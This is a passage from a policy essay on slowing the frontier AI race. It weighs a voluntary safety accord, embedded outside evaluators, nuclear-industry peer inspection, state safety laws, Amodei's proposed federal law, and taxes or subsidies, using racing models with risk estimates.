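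The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, but it sets no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

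The accord does make it easier to go first with outside audits. A company that lets auditors in risks leaks and embarrassing findings, and those risks are easier to accept when five others have promised to do the same. But the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for each company to "partner with" an auditor, which seems to let it choose its own. Gan points out that the accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and keep the findings private without breaking its promise.

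### Safety duties without a speed limit

Gan used the model of three racing labs to estimate how much a safety duty could achieve if it did not limit the labs' speed. The table starts from the main scenario, in which each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, and shows how the risk of catastrophe changes if every lab has to devote more.

| Required safety share | Capability research by racing labs | Risk if labs race | Risk if a common rule also sets their speed |
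|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs speed up because better safety research makes going faster less dangerous, while the prize for winning stays the same. By Gan's formulas, a safety share of 25% would have cut the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept their original speed. Racing faster therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

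The remaining benefit is considerable. It is slightly larger than the benefit of one lab almost abandoning capability research on its own, which brought the risk down to 57%, and no lab has to fall behind to achieve it. The offset may also be smaller in practice. Labs that spend 25% of their computing on safety and 75% on capability research have no computing left for customers. The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so this doesn't affect them, but a real company would run out of money.

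Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. But the model assumes that safety work and speed are separate choices. If an auditor finds that a control doesn't work and the board postpones a release until the control is fixed, the accord will have slowed that company a little.

### What if labs published their capability research?

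In the same model, labs would slow down without any limit on speed if each of them immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. They would put about 0.06% of their computing into capability research, the same share as under a common rule. There are two reasons for this:

- All the labs would work from the same findings, so none could get ahead, and speed would no longer affect who wins the prize.
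- Each lab's research would move every lab forward. A lab that now counts only a third of the danger it adds would also get only a third of the usual effect on its own arrival date. It would therefore weigh danger against speed in the same proportion as the industry as a whole.

Publishing capability research would in effect make it a public good, so labs would tend to underinvest in it. That is normally a problem, but here it would help because the labs are going too fast.

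Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. Labs would probably publish late, they would keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read what they published. Even a short delay would bring back part of the contest. With Gan's numbers, a lab with a four-month head start on two evenly matched rivals would win the prize about 40% of the time instead of 33%. Publication would also help anyone who wanted to build dangerous AI without safeguards, a risk that Gan's model leaves out. A government that cares about its lead over China is unlikely to require publication.

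### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by giving outside evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six staff of the nonprofit METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
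| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each |
| Who controls publication | METR, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions | The evaluators, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

These terms seem good enough for checking whether a company's safeguards work as it describes. They are less suited to policing a slowdown, because rivals would need to know how fast a company's unreleased models were improving, and the company would want to redact that information. Evaluators could address this by publishing only whether the company had stayed within an agreed limit. METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle apply the same test to each. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026)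 also argues that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

Verification does not settle what happens after a breach. Karpf's objection that bank supervisors depend on government penalties applies here, because an embedded evaluator can do no more than publish a critical report or leave.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The American nuclear industry shows how far an industry can go in inspecting itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, nuclear utilities feared that another accident at any plant could shut down every plant. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because of this shared risk.

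INPO inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other utilities. It grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives when they meet, but not with the public. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

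American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement. The government regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and companies that ran reactors well bought plants from companies that didn't.

Peer pressure sometimes failed without the regulator's help. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

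AI developers may share a reputation in the same way, and there are few enough of them for their chief executives to meet in one room. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would be looking at a competitor's work, which was rarely a problem for nuclear engineers in the 1980s because most utilities were local monopolies. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, though they lack the influence of fellow executives. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

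### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have made some safety duties compulsory for large developers. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer with annual revenue above $500m must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. The state can fine it up to $1m per violation.

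New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the act applies the same revenue threshold, also requires published frameworks, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes broadly similar duties. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

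These laws remove part of the cost of going first, because a developer that would have published a framework anyway now knows that its large rivals must publish one too. They also let the state punish a company that breaks its published promises, which the Seoul commitments of 2024 did not. But each company still writes its own framework, and a company that promises more can be fined for more, which gives companies some reason to promise little.

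The fines are also tiny. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1m on computing about every 13 minutes. A fine of that size may be enough to make a company file a report on time, especially as a public violation could hurt it in court. None of the three laws limits how fast companies can develop AI, and a $1m fine would not stop a company from breaking such a limit.

Another weakness of reporting duties is that companies may be unsure when they apply. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that this duty depends on a single definition, and that OpenAI left one incident unreported in May 2026, possibly because it was unclear whether the duty applied.

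### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes five principles for a stronger law:

- **Risk assessments.** A company must assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it must disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
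- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer must give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company must wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable new model to help build later ones.
- **Pacing.** A qualified agency stops the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

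Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and doesn't think obeying it should protect a company from lawsuits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train, and that this is the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

The waiting period would address the race most directly. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. By a rough estimate from Gan's model, a lab that fell two months behind two evenly matched rivals would lose about 5.5% of its expected payoff before counting any benefit from lower risk. If all three labs were delayed by two months, each would lose only 0.5%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%, so most of the danger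 would remain.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how to pace development beyond that. In September, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for capability research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers limits based on capability, because they reward a company for making its models safer. A company that solved a safety problem would be allowed to move ahead. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can count chips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a very capable model is safe, so an agency's decisions under capability limits would depend on contested judgments.

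An agency also needs enough staff to make those judgments in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal centre would have to test frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Under such a rule, a company might gain by releasing a model when the centre was busiest.

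No federal law looks imminent. Trump opposes one and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball.

### When regulation makes things worse

A common rule can do harm if the risk it prevents was worth taking. *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and others, examines this with a model in which companies race for a prize. Companies that skip safety precautions move faster but may suffer a setback that makes them lose everything.

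Suppose that skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, and that two careful companies would each earn an average of 50 per year of development. If only one company is careful, it loses the race and earns nothing. When the prize is large compared with everything else the companies earn, the model gives these payoffs:

| Chance of a setback | Each company, if both are careful | Each company, if both skip precautions | A company that skips them alone |
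|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

At a 20% risk, both companies do better if they both skip precautions, so a rule that made them careful would leave them worse off. At 50%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the rule would help. At 80%, a company that skips precautions does worse than if both were careful, even if it is the only one skipping them, and careful companies tend to prevail without a rule. With these numbers, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

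Han and colleagues also find that companies can be too careful in a long race, and a government may then need to encourage them to take risks. They conclude that regulators need to know how long a race will last before deciding what to do.

The model measures success by what the companies earn. If setbacks also hurt the public, regulation is worthwhile at much lower risks, so a risk of catastrophe below the 33% threshold could still justify it. The more useful lesson is that a rule written for dangerous systems could hold back ordinary, harmless products. Han and colleagues later suggested a way to avoid this in *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. Companies would choose whether to make a safety promise and face a penalty only if they broke it. California's law works partly like this, but large developers must publish a framework.

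### Taxes and subsidies

A government can also use a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their actions do to others. A lab that speeds up harms its rivals by adding to the shared danger and by reducing their chance of winning the prize. In Gan's main scenario, a tax of about 2.7% of a lab's expected payoff for each month by which it sped up would lead labs to choose the same pace as a common rule. For a company worth $1tn, that is $27bn for each month. The tax would be higher if it also covered the harm to everyone outside the industry.

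A government can't tax time directly, so it would probably tax the computing power that labs use for capability research. Labs would then have a reason to describe capability research as safety work or customer service. The tax would also require the kind of audited computing records that Dean and Larsen propose.

A tax on all computing would be easier to collect, but it would make safety research more expensive too. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager studied this effect in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). In their model, developers divide spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the developers are alike, a higher price for computing makes the outcome safer only if performance increases faster with computing than safety does.

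For example, suppose performance is proportional to the computing used for it, and safety is proportional to the square root of the computing used for it. If a tax halves both amounts of computing, performance falls by 50% but safety by only 29%, so the developer has more safety for each unit of performance. If safety depended more heavily on computing than performance did, the same tax would make the race more dangerous. Much safety research currently takes little computing compared with training a frontier model, which favours the tax, but automated safety research could change that.

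Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as small as one likes. Subsidising a developer that is *much* more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but if the developer is only somewhat more concerned, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. A government that wants to back the most responsible company therefore has to judge how much more responsible it is, when every company would claim to deserve the money.

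The choice between a tax and a limit depends on whether too much harm or too much cost would be worse. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that if regulators are unsure how much it costs companies to cut back, they can't predict how much harm will remain under a tax or how much companies will have to spend under a limit. A limit is better when a little too much activity does a lot of damage, which seems closer to the situation of a company approaching a dangerous capability. Taxes and subsidies seem better suited to raising overall safety spending, where a moderate error would do less harm.

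### Would rules protect the biggest companies?

Critics of AI regulation say that it would protect the companies that are already ahead. If complying with a law costs $10m a year, a company with $10bn of revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100m pays 10%. Incumbents may therefore support rules because they burden smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this for supporting regulation.

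Lawmakers can deal with most of this problem by exempting smaller companies. The three state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would also vary its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An exemption based on revenue could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a threshold based on capability or computing power might be better. A company that trains frontier models has to spend billions on computing anyway, so a few million dollars for audits would hardly keep it out of the market.

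Requiring a licence to train a model is harder to defend on these grounds, because an agency could delay a newcomer for years while established companies continued to sell their models. Having fewer competitors might make the race safer, as in Gan's model, but customers would probably pay more, and fewer companies would control a very powerful technology.

### Would they freeze weak methods or drive work abroad?

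Safety methods are immature, so a law that required today's tests could lead companies to keep using them after better ones appeared. Rules can avoid this by requiring a result and leaving the method open. A 1984 US rule, for example, let car makers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. Regulators could check the result in a crash test, but AI has no equally accepted test yet. Until one exists, legislators can require assessments and outside evaluators, let an agency update the tests, and give the most detailed rules an expiry date.

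Waiting for better methods is also risky. Leicht expects governments to try to control the pace of AI sooner or later, perhaps because harmful incidents keep happening, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one by then.

A state or country can discourage developers from moving abroad to escape strict rules by applying those rules to every company that sells there, wherever it trains its models. Few developers would give up California's customers to avoid an audit. Rules tied to sales don't cover a company that trains a dangerous model abroad and uses it only internally. But moving frontier training takes huge data centres, a lot of electricity and advanced chips, and the United States controls exports of the chips.

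American rules can't bind developers already in China. Slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, as Lifland and colleagues argued, but probably not enough to preserve the American lead through a long slowdown. Audits and incident reports hardly reduce that lead, so this objection is much weaker against them than against a strict limit on the pace of development.
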